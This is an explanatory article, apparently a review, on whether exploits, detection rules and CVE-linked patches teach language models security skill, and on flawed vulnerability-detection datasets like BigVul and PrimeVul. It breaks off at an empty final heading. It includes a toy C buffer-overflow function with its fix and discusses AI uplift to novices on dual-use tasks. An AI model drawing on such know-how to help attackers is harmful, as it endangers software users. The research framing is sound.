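# Exploits, Detection Rules and Security Patches as Training Data for Language Models

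## What are exploits, detection rules and security patches, and how do models learn from them?

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Much of that text is computer code, including three main kinds from security work. A proof-of-concept exploit is a program or input that triggers a flaw in software, to show that the flaw is real. A detection rule is a machine-readable pattern that flags signs of an attack or a flaw in logs, files, network traffic or source code. A security patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Researchers want to know whether this code gives a model engineering skill that written explanations of security do not, and whether it also makes the model more useful to attackers.

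### The life of a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. One public catalogue, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists types of weakness, such as a missing bounds check. Another, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), lists individual vulnerabilities and gives each its own number.

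A researcher, a user or one of the vendor's own engineers usually finds a vulnerability before it becomes public, and an outside finder normally reports it to the vendor. The finder or the vendor then requests a CVE number. More than 400 organisations can assign these numbers (Heng, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*), and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. If a vendor can't assign numbers and won't request one, the finder can request one from MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE catalogue.

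Meanwhile the vendor's developers write the patch. In open-source projects they may publish it before anyone announces the flaw. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) described this order in the Firefox browser. The bug report stayed restricted to a trusted group, but the reviewed patch went into the public code repository before the update and the announcement came out. Fixes commonly come before announcements elsewhere too. Heng and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 312 vulnerabilities in Java software and found that the fix preceded disclosure in 86% of them. For one flaw in the mail server Apache James, the CVE number existed from early August 2017 with no description. The project released the fixed version and announced it on 19 October, and the description was added to the CVE record the next day.

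Not every case follows this pattern. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a lifecycle model from a centre that coordinates disclosures, distinguishes between a fix being ready and users installing it, and between an exploit being published and the first attack being observed. Attackers can use unpublished exploits and may never use some published ones. Vendors also sometimes ship silent fixes, repairing a flaw without telling the public that it existed.

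Researchers publish proof-of-concept exploits to back up a claim and to let defenders test their own systems, but most vulnerabilities never get one. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues that found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs, about 4%. Estimates of how soon the code appears differ widely. Householder's team found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who looked only at vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks, found a median of 610 days after disclosure. Much of that gap may exist because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date only the first exploit their own sources had logged, so they missed any earlier copies elsewhere.

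Detection rules tend to come last. Security analysts write them by hand, one vulnerability at a time, so that monitoring software can raise an alarm when somebody tries the attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh et al., 2026) checked 45 CVEs against three widely used rule formats. Only 37 had ever received a rule, and for 33 of those a public exploit came first, by a median of 22 days. The sample favours that result because the paper's method needs public exploit code to work from. The comparison doesn't apply to the 96% of vulnerabilities that have no public exploit.

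### What ties the code to the flaw

A patch on its own is a few changed lines. It becomes CVE-annotated when somebody links its commit (the recorded change in a project's history) to a CVE number, and through that number to a CWE type. These links are less complete than one might expect.

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* require each record to identify an affected product and a type of vulnerability, and to include a prose description and at least one public reference. The rules recommend, but do not require, a CWE number and the version that contains the fix. Their list of minimum contents does not include the commit that makes the fix. For example, the record for CVE-2023-32847, which appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, has a CWE number and gives "a missing bounds check" as the cause, but its description identifies the patch only by a vendor's reference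 number. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 3,168 exploited vulnerabilities with no dated evidence of a patch. Of these, 821 had a reference tagged as a patch, and 182 of those references led to a commit or a proposed code change.

Researchers who want labelled patches therefore have to build many of the links themselves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) describes how they search commit messages for keywords, follow references from advisories, or run a classifier over the code. When Loose and colleagues had experts audit the results, the labelling errors were concentrated in commits without a CVE.

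The CWE labels also have gaps. Many of them came from analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, a service of the US standards agency NIST that also adds severity scores and product lists to CVE records. According to MITRE's *2024 key insights* (2024), many records from the first half of 2024 never got a CWE label from those analysts. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). They have risen much faster since. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to 47,801 new records for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December.

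A flaw with a CVE number may be minor. The Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, then gave them to thousands of routine bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions. Collections of "CVE patches" from before and after that date may therefore contain rather different kinds of fixes.

### Predicting the next token

A model does not read code as a programmer does. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

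$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared, given everything before it. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, while one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Tokens the model found unlikely therefore account for most of the sum, and the model learns very little from text it can already predict.

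The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose ten functions in a corpus open identically, but seven then check a length and three don't. The best prediction after that opening is 70% for the check and 30% for its absence, regardless of which version is safe.

### Where training data enters

Developers train a model in stages, and "training data" can mean the material for any of them.

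| Stage | What the model trains on | How security code can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A vast mix of web text, books and code | Patches, exploits and rules that happen to sit in public repositories |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix meant to strengthen chosen skills | Code histories or repair exercises that the developer adds on purpose |
| Fine-tuning | Example requests with the desired answers | A flawed function as the request, the repaired one as the answer |
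| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, each with a score | A vulnerable program to repair, with tests that decide the score |

Pretraining and mid-training use the loss above on every token. Fine-tuning commonly uses the same loss but counts only the tokens of the answer, so the flawed function in the table would serve as context and the model would not be trained to write it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a task x, a program or a person gives it a score R(x, y), and training raises the average score. A model can therefore get better at repairing code with only broken programs and a way to test them, without any human-written patches.

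Anyone with access to a base model, one that has been through pretraining but has not yet learned to follow instructions, can also resume next-token training on text from a single field. This is called continued pretraining. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a model on about five billion tokens of security text.

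A result from one stage of training may not hold at another. If a developer removes exploits from the pretraining data and the model turns out poor at hacking, later reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could undo that result. Similarly, an experiment that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand insecure functions is weak evidence of what the same functions would do scattered through a pretraining corpus. Test methods also differ by stage. Kassianik and colleagues had to show base models five worked examples before each question, because such models often fail to follow a plain instruction, while instruction-tuned models got the question alone. A base model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it did not understand the task.

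### One missing check

The function below, written in the programming language C, illustrates the difference between kinds of data. It stores a user's name in a field with room for 32 characters.

```c
struct user { char name[32]; };

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

The `memcpy` line copies `len` characters into the field, and the line after it adds the zero that marks the end of a string in C. Neither line asks whether `len` characters fit. With a longer name, the function overwrites whatever lies next to the field in memory. The fix is one line, placed just before the copy:

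```c
    if (len >= sizeof(u->name)) return;
```

The comparison must be `>=`, not `>`, because the buffer also needs room for the terminating zero. The bug's label is CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. The University of Bamberg's *CWE-787* page, using MITRE's wording, defines this as any write past the end or before the beginning of the intended buffer. The mistake is old but still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it fifth, down from second the year before.

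The same fact can also be written as a proof of concept or a detection rule. A proof of concept for this toy example would be a test that passes in a 32-character name and reports the overwrite. A detection rule for source code would flag any `memcpy` whose length the function never compares with the size of the destination.

Suppose a model trains on the flawed function alone. After the opening brace, the loss is lower if the model gives `memcpy` a high probability. Nothing in the text shows that anything is missing, so the model gets slightly better at writing the function with the flaw. If the corpus had contained the repaired version instead, training would have raised the probability of `if` after the same opening. The model learns to write whichever version programmers wrote more often.

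With the before-and-after pair, the flawed version becomes context for the repaired one. Most of the repaired version is a copy, and a competent model predicts copied text almost perfectly. If the unchanged code takes 60 tokens at a loss of 0.01 each, and the new line takes 12 tokens at a loss of 2 each (the figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible), the new line accounts for 24 of the 24.6 units of loss, or nearly 98%. Training therefore focuses on what to add to this particular code, including the choice between `>` and `>=`. But the pair doesn't include the reason for the change. Programmers add early returns for many purposes, and a model could lower its loss here by learning that habit without understanding memory.

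A label such as "CWE-787" names the type of weakness being fixed, and its position affects what the model learns. If the label comes after the pair, the model learns to diagnose the weakness by predicting the label from the code. If it comes before, the model learns to repair a weakness whose type is given. The label also links this function to others that look nothing like it but share the number, and to prose that mentions out-of-bounds writes. Training treats wrong labels the same as right ones, and wrong labels occur in large batches. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the dates recorded as when attackers exploited a flaw were actually the dates when somebody published an exploit, because one data collector had filed them under the wrong heading.

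### Security code that nobody selected

Developers can collect this material without looking for it, because general code corpora come largely from public repositories, where open-source projects keep their patches and many researchers post their exploits. Shoaib and colleagues matched 14,933 public proofs of concept to 7,031 CVEs. Loose and colleagues merged existing collections into a set of 183,106 commits from 8,092 projects, about a third of them labelled as vulnerability fixes. These counts cover what is publicly available and don't show how much of it any particular model trained on, though a broad collection of public code would very likely include some of it.

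A corpus that keeps only the latest version of each file will contain the repaired `set_name` but not the flawed one, and no commit connecting them. The explanation of the flaw may also be missing. Kassianik and colleagues found that the English-language filter behind FineWeb, a large public web corpus, would discard CVE descriptions because their abbreviations and broken sentences do not look enough like English. A general-purpose model can therefore train on thousands of fixes without the records that explain them. An experiment that adds security code to such a model's training data is nearly always adding to an unknown amount already there.

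## Why might security code hold knowledge that prose leaves out?

The argument for training on security code starts from the observation that experts know more than they write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone writing a vulnerability report can skip a detail without noticing, but a program that lacks the detail usually won't run or won't do its job. Code may therefore contain some of what the report leaves out, and a model trained on the code may learn it.

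### What reports omit

Experts leave things unsaid for different reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is the judgement people pick up by belonging to a group, such as a master baker's sense of when a loaf is good enough to sell. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he sees no way at present to spell out the third. His early research followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser. They had to spend time with people who had already built one, but much of what they learned there was relational.

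Vulnerability reports have many relational gaps. For *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) had experienced analysts spend 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software. Using only the reports from a single popular security forum, the analysts succeeded in between 4.5% and 43.8% of cases. When they pooled every reference they could find and filled ordinary gaps with common sense, they reached 54.9%. Their own debugging and troubleshooting then raised the figure to 95.9%.

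More than 87% of the pooled reports lacked installation options or configuration details, but an experienced analyst could often guess those. The more serious omissions were the proof-of-concept file (missing in 11.7% of cases) and an account of how to trigger the flaw (missing in 26.4%). An exploit contains that information, so the result supports the argument that code holds knowledge prose leaves out. But it doesn't measure prose alone. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) points out that Mu's team counted technical reports, blog posts and proofs of concept together as "reports". Many of the cases that the analysts could not reproduce from the pooled material did come with code.

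### What each kind of code records

A CVE record might describe the flaw in the `set_name` function from the previous section only as "a missing bounds check". Whoever writes the patch must decide where the check goes, whether to compare with `>` or `>=`, and what to do when the name is too long, such as returning silently, shortening the name or reporting an error. The finished patch records these decisions and so shows what the maintainers judged to be a sufficient fix, though they may have judged wrongly.

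Sometimes a security patch doesn't change the faulty code. According to *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020), many fixes that mention a CVE only update a library, because the flaw was in the library. Such a patch may change only a version number, and a model can learn very little about the weakness from it.

A detection rule reflects what defenders think separates an attack from normal use. Suppose an analyst writes a rule for network traffic that carries names to `set_name`. Flagging every name of 32 characters or more would catch every overflow, but if the same traffic also feeds a newer version with a larger field, the rule would also flag legitimate long names. The analyst might set the threshold at 200 and accept that some small overflows will get through. An advisory probably wouldn't mention that trade-off. The threshold depends on what the analyst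 knows about ordinary traffic, although the rule doesn't include that traffic.

An exploit shows that certain conditions were enough to trigger the flaw, but not that all of them were necessary. Its author may have tested only one version on one machine, and may have left in steps that make no difference. A human reader can check whether a line matters by deleting it and running the program again. A model in pretraining gets only the text, and it is trained to predict the useless lines as well as the essential ones.

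### What finished code leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that a program is a poor record of what its programmers know. He described how a group B set out to extend a compiler written by a group A. Group B had the full annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without group A's help, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it ineffective.

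Naur concluded that programmers have a "theory" of their program that its text does not contain. They can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change it. His claim that rebuilding this theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible" seems too strong for his evidence, a handful of cases from his own and his colleagues' experience with large systems. A one-line bounds check has much less theory behind it than a compiler does, but his point about justification still applies to small patches. Anyone can see that the repaired `set_name` returns silently, but not whether its author considered reporting an error, or why they decided against it.

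Published security code also leaves out the search for the flaw. The person who found the flaw in `set_name` may have had some reason for looking in that program, read fifty harmless functions before finding it, and tried several inputs that did nothing. None of this is in the final exploit, and people rarely publish exploits that failed. A model can therefore learn from a collection of exploits what a working attack looks like, but the collection will contain few examples of a promising lead that an expert followed and then dropped.

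A model can learn something from results alone, so it is unclear how much it matters when prose leaves out the procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which training documents two models relied on, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 35 billion. They ranked five million documents by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of a given answer would change if a document had counted for more in training. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, but the influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, in formulas or in code.

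If that carries over to security, it matters which procedure a document demonstrates. An exploit shows how to trigger a flaw, so it might help a model trigger similar ones, but it doesn't show how to find flaws. A patch shows the finished repair without the steps that led to it. This is an extrapolation, because Ruis and colleagues tested only simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

Two later experiments suggest that training on worked reasoning helps. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding a large and varied set of reasoning examples to pretraining raised average scores by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) used a more artificial task, in which a model had to follow a chain of relationships from one person to another. The researchers trained models on bare statements of the relationships, on worked chains, or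 on mixtures of the two. On questions that used relationships missing from the worked chains, models trained on mixtures did better than models trained on either source alone. By analogy, a model might gain most from security code that comes with both the facts about a flaw and an account of how somebody worked it out, though public repositories seldom include such an account.

### Is knowledge in code still tacit?

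There is also a conceptual objection that knowledge written into a program is no longer tacit, because anyone who can read the program can have it. Collins doesn't see a puzzle here, because in his view the same knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another, depending on how people can pass it on at the time. The argument for security code still holds if it is limited to the claim that code makes explicit some things that reports leave tacit.

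If the knowledge that prose leaves out is relational, a better report could hold it just as well. For example, "Reject any length of 32 or more before the copy, because the terminating zero needs a place" covers everything important in the `set_name` patch and also gives the reason. The advantage of code is then practical, because most authors don't write reports like that, while a program with a missing detail tends to break. Language models might be able to put some of the missing knowledge into prose themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used models to turn the tacit knowledge of expert tutors into written guidelines, then gave them to novice tutors who had to respond to students' mistakes.

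Collective knowledge is harder to locate because no single patch shows what a project's maintainers generally accept as a good fix. Several thousand patches, however, might contain enough regularities for a model to imitate their judgement. Collins would not call this imitation knowledge, since he reserves the word for beings who share human social life, but for training it only matters whether the imitation works on new cases.

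### Does code improve reasoning in general?

Some researchers think models learn more than programming from code. If they learn step-by-step reasoning, they might learn it from security code too, regardless of what that code records about security. Early results were encouraging. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained partly on code, did better on a set of reasoning tasks than a text-only model with 13 billion.

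Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters for *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), the most thorough of the earlier studies. In one set of runs, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, 3.4% better than with no code (all changes are relative). It fell by 18.3% when the model trained only on code. Factual knowledge was already down 3.4% at 25% code, and it was down 31% at 75%. A different recipe, which used equal parts code and text first and then mostly text, improved reasoning by 8.2% over text alone.

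Later work found a less consistent effect. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) replaced some of the text with code in one set of experiments and added code to a fixed amount of text in another. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured answers, but could harm it on purely linguistic and factual tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that the effect of more code could differ even between tests of the same general type, and warned that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

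*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that training on code improves reasoning. Zhao and colleagues assembled about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, with comments removed, from documents that mix code with explanation. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. The models trained on the programs were much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. They scored 47.16% lower on one set of olympiad problems, but almost the same on simple school problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from mixed documents. Aryabumi's team, for instance, had counted web-page markup as code.

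Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same by replacing the programs with more of everything else, including mathematics, so some of the 14.38% loss may reflect the benefit of extra mathematics. The distinction between bare and explained code still seems important for security material. A patch stripped of its commit message belongs with the standalone programs, and an advisory that walks through the faulty lines belongs with the mixed documents.

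In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters to test which features of code help. They compared training on ordinary text, on unaltered code and on about a dozen altered versions of that code. Damaging the code's structure, such as by removing all the spaces, hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, such as by renaming variables. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code. The same programs rewritten as numbered steps in plain English generally did worst.

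That last comparison is close to the one this argument needs, because it changed the form from code to prose while keeping the content roughly constant. But Waheed and colleagues also found that code with nonsensical or misleading comments often did nearly as well as the original. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that abstract sequences improved performance on algorithmic tasks, and that the benefit disappeared when the sequences were shuffled. Structure seems to account for much of the benefit in both cases, though some structures are more useful than others. In *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), Twist, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on code of varying complexity. The gains typically peaked in the middle of the range, and some sets of code gave no gain.

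These studies do not settle whether security code teaches a model things that prose leaves out. If code helps because of its structure, a sorting program might help as much as a patch. The tacit-knowledge argument is about the code's content, specifically what a particular programmer knew about a particular flaw. Waheed and colleagues could not have detected that benefit, because a language model wrote all of their code answers. Most of the studies also measured mathematics, common sense or general knowledge, and none tested whether a model could find or repair a vulnerability. A direct test would train one model on prose about a set of flaws and another on the code, with the facts matched as closely as possible, then test both on flaws that neither had seen.

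### The comparison with biology

Researchers in biosecurity have had a similar debate about whether language models can pass on laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without, a difference well within chance, though the group with models got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some bodily skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

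In contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Physical skill may not explain the whole contrast with Hong's trial, because the two studies used different tasks and some of the failures in Hong's trial weren't physical. In the DNA-cloning task, for example, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Models have also improved considerably since the summer of 2025.

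Security work is much closer to Zhang's setting than to Hong's. It requires hardly any somatic knowledge, such as steady hands, and the training text is in the same medium as the task. Programs can also be checked quickly, whereas growing cells takes days. A model can write a patch, run the tests and try again when they fail, which exposes it to some of the dead ends that published code leaves out. This weakens the case for collecting security code as much as it strengthens it, because a model that can practise needs other people's finished solutions less.

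Running a program doesn't reveal everything about it, however. Mu's analysts could see at once that an attempted exploit had not crashed its target, but they had very little information about why. The 43 security professionals whom Mu and colleagues surveyed had the same difficulty and relied heavily on manual debugging and guesswork. A patch can also pass every test its author thought of and still leave another way to reach the flaw.

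## What do models learn from patches tied to known vulnerabilities?

Researchers have often used CVE-annotated patches to train models for vulnerability detection, which means predicting whether code contains a security flaw. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on the subject from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and in 88% of them the model judged one function at a time. The patches supply the labels, on the assumption that a function was vulnerable before its fix and safe afterwards. The scores looked very good for several years but fell sharply once researchers cleaned the data, and the reasons help show what the models had been learning.

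### From a CVE number to a labelled function

The public datasets BigVul (2020), CVEfixes (2021) and DiverseVul (2023) were built in much the same way. According to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), they use fixing commits found through the National Vulnerability Database and public bug trackers. They label the old version of every function a commit changed as vulnerable, and label the new version and any functions the commit didn't change as harmless. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that MegaVul (2024) also treats every changed function as vulnerable before the patch.

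A program can apply this rule to hundreds of thousands of functions. Experts who check each function by hand get better labels but far fewer of them. SVEN, a hand-checked set, has 1,606 functions and covers nine types of weakness.

The rule works well on the `set_name` patch from the first section, which adds one line to one function. But if the maintainers had fixed the flaw by passing the field's size to `set_name` as an extra argument, every function that calls `set_name` would have had to change too, and the dataset would label the old versions of all those functions vulnerable.

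### How the labels go wrong

Wrong labels are common. Two members of Risse's team spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul, DiverseVul and the older Devign dataset. Only 39% of the BigVul functions were the source of a vulnerability, compared with 47% for Devign and 65% for DiverseVul. Knock-on changes, like the extra argument above, caused between 38% and 66% of the errors, depending on the dataset. Unrelated edits, such as new comments or deleted spaces, caused another 8% to 31%. The rest came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability. These were rare in DiverseVul but caused more than half of the errors in Devign, which was built by searching commit messages for security-related words.

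The share of labels found correct depends on who checks them. Ding and colleagues found that only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels in Devign were correct, about half of Risse's figure. Both samples were small, but experts also seem to disagree about what counts as vulnerable. Risse's two checkers agreed on only 82% of functions before discussing their differences.

The link between a CVE and a commit is much more reliable. When Loose and colleagues had experts check whole commits, the label was correct for 91% of fixes with a CVE. It was correct for only 29% of fixes without one, or 67% if the experts also counted security-related changes that nobody could realistically exploit. For CVE-annotated patches, most labelling errors seem to arise when a dataset turns one correctly labelled commit into several labelled functions.

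Duplicates cause a separate problem, because a model can correctly classify a function in the test data by memorizing a copy in the training data. Researchers usually split these datasets at random, so the repaired version of a function can also end up in the training data while the flawed version is in the test data. Some commits fix the same mistake in several functions, and a random split can divide those between the training and test data too. BigVul also contains some functions twice with opposite labels.

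Ding's team built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They merged BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a fourth set, and removed duplicates, ignoring differences in spaces and line breaks. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function its commit changed, if the CVE description named it, or if the description named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. They also sorted the commits by date, so that models are trained on the oldest 80% and tested on the newest 10%. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. Its labels are cleaner, but the strict labelling rules leave out many fixes that span several functions.

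| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92%, depending on the rule | 0% |

### Why accuracy misleads

About 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test data are vulnerable (695 vulnerable and 25,216 harmless). A sample of 1,000 functions with the same proportion would contain 27 vulnerable functions and 973 harmless ones. On this sample, a hypothetical detector A labels every function "safe", while a hypothetical detector B finds 20 of the 27 vulnerable functions but also raises 49 false alarms.

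| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 0 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49 |
| Correct answers | 973 | 20 + 924 = 944 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 94.4% |

Detector A is useless but has the higher accuracy. The same thing happened when Ding's team fine-tuned five open models on PrimeVul. Their accuracy ranged from 96.65% to 97.02%, and a program that always answers "safe" would have scored higher than all five.

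Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of flaws found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{flaws found}}{2 \times \text{flaws found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{flaws missed}}$$

Detector A has an F1 of zero, and detector B has 40/96, or about 42%. But F1 also depends on how common flaws are. If half of the functions were vulnerable, detector B would score about 83% with the same error rates. Ding and colleagues added a stricter measure, which is how many flaws a detector misses when its threshold is set to raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless functions. In the example above, that would allow only four false alarms.

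### The fall in scores and the paired test

The PrimeVul results date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced the ones Ding's team tested, but the results still show how much the data had inflated the scores. StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when the team trained and tested it on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. When the team trained it on PrimeVul instead, it scored 18.05%. Under the 0.5% limit on false alarms, it still missed about 90% of the flaws.

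The fall from 68% to 18% is the fairer comparison, because the 3% comes from a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. But the experiment doesn't show how much each difference between BigVul and PrimeVul contributed to that fall. PrimeVul has better labels, no exact copies and a split by date. Vulnerable functions are also about half as common in it as in BigVul, which lowers F1 by itself.

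The team's paired test avoids the problem of rarity. Each pair consists of one function before and after its fix, like the two versions of `set_name`, and a model is correct only if it labels the old version vulnerable and the new one safe. StarCoder2 did this for 2.3% of pairs and labeled both versions safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, which reasoned step by step before answering, was correct on 12.94%. Random guessing scored 22.7%, so Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than chance.

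That conclusion is a little too harsh. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) considers a detector that ignores the code and flags each function with a fixed probability p. It gets a pair right with probability p(1−p), and it is equally likely to reverse the pair by flagging the repaired version and clearing the flawed one. A coin toss therefore gets 25% of pairs right, while a detector that flags 90% of functions gets only 9%, although neither uses the code. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives zero for any such detector. GPT-4 reversed 8.33% of the pairs and had a net score of 4.6 points, so it had learned something, but not much, about the difference between flawed and repaired code.

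### What the classifiers rely on

A detector can score well on unpaired data without recognising flaws. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published system reached 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best reached 68%. It reached only 11% on DiverseVul, so that dataset may contain fewer such shortcuts.

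Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) offer one possible explanation in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* They counted operations that often go wrong in C programs, such as memory allocation, array access and division, in four datasets. In BigVul, vulnerable functions contained 146 of these operations on average, while harmless ones contained 50. A model could do fairly well on BigVul by flagging long functions with many such operations.

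Steenhoek's team also examined which parts of the code influenced four small language models. For each function, they compared the tokens inside the listed operations with an equal number of tokens that had most influenced the prediction. They measured overlap as the number of tokens that appeared in both groups divided by the number that appeared in at least one. By two of their three methods, the median overlap was between 10% and 20%, which means that only about a fifth to a third of the most influential tokens lay in the listed operations. One dataset took its labels from the reports of Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the program. On that dataset, the most influential tokens had an overlap of less than 7% with the exact paths that Infer had reported as leading to a bug.

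The models could use the information when the team pointed it out. Copying the listed operations to the beginning of the input raised F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points. However, the list only marks places where something might go wrong, not confirmed faults. It includes the copying function `strcpy` but not `memcpy`, so in `set_name` it would mark the accesses to `u->name` but not the copy itself. The mistake in `set_name` is a missing line, which has no tokens for a model to focus on.

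Pairs remove many of these shortcuts because the two versions have nearly the same words and length. However, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that flawed functions paired with their patches were much harder for models to learn from than flawed functions mixed with other harmless code. Models trained on the other harmless code without writing out their reasoning scored well on similar tests, but flagged many repaired functions because they resembled the flawed ones. *PatchCon* (2026) tries to correct this by giving each function's own patch more weight during training than other harmless code.

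### Functions that cannot be judged alone

Part of the difficulty is that a function alone may not show whether it is vulnerable. `set_name`, for example, is dangerous only if some caller can pass it a name of 32 characters or more. Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions whose "vulnerable" label had survived their audit and found that none of the flaws could be confirmed from the function alone. In nearly all cases, the missing information was either what another function did or what values the callers could pass in. One function from DiverseVul divides by a number it receives as an argument. It crashes if the number is zero, but nothing in the function shows whether that can happen.

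They then took 90 functions labeled "secure" and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. This was fairly easy to do, since an invented program can pass a bad value to almost any function, and a reviewer might still consider some of the functions riskier than others. Still, the result means that the label often depends on code the model never sees. A model trained on such labels has to guess from features that happen to correlate with them.

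This objection applies less to the paired test, because a reader who can't tell whether `set_name` is exploitable can still see that the version with the length check is safer. But the model sees and judges each version separately, and a cautious reviewer might reasonably flag both.

### Newer models and newer data

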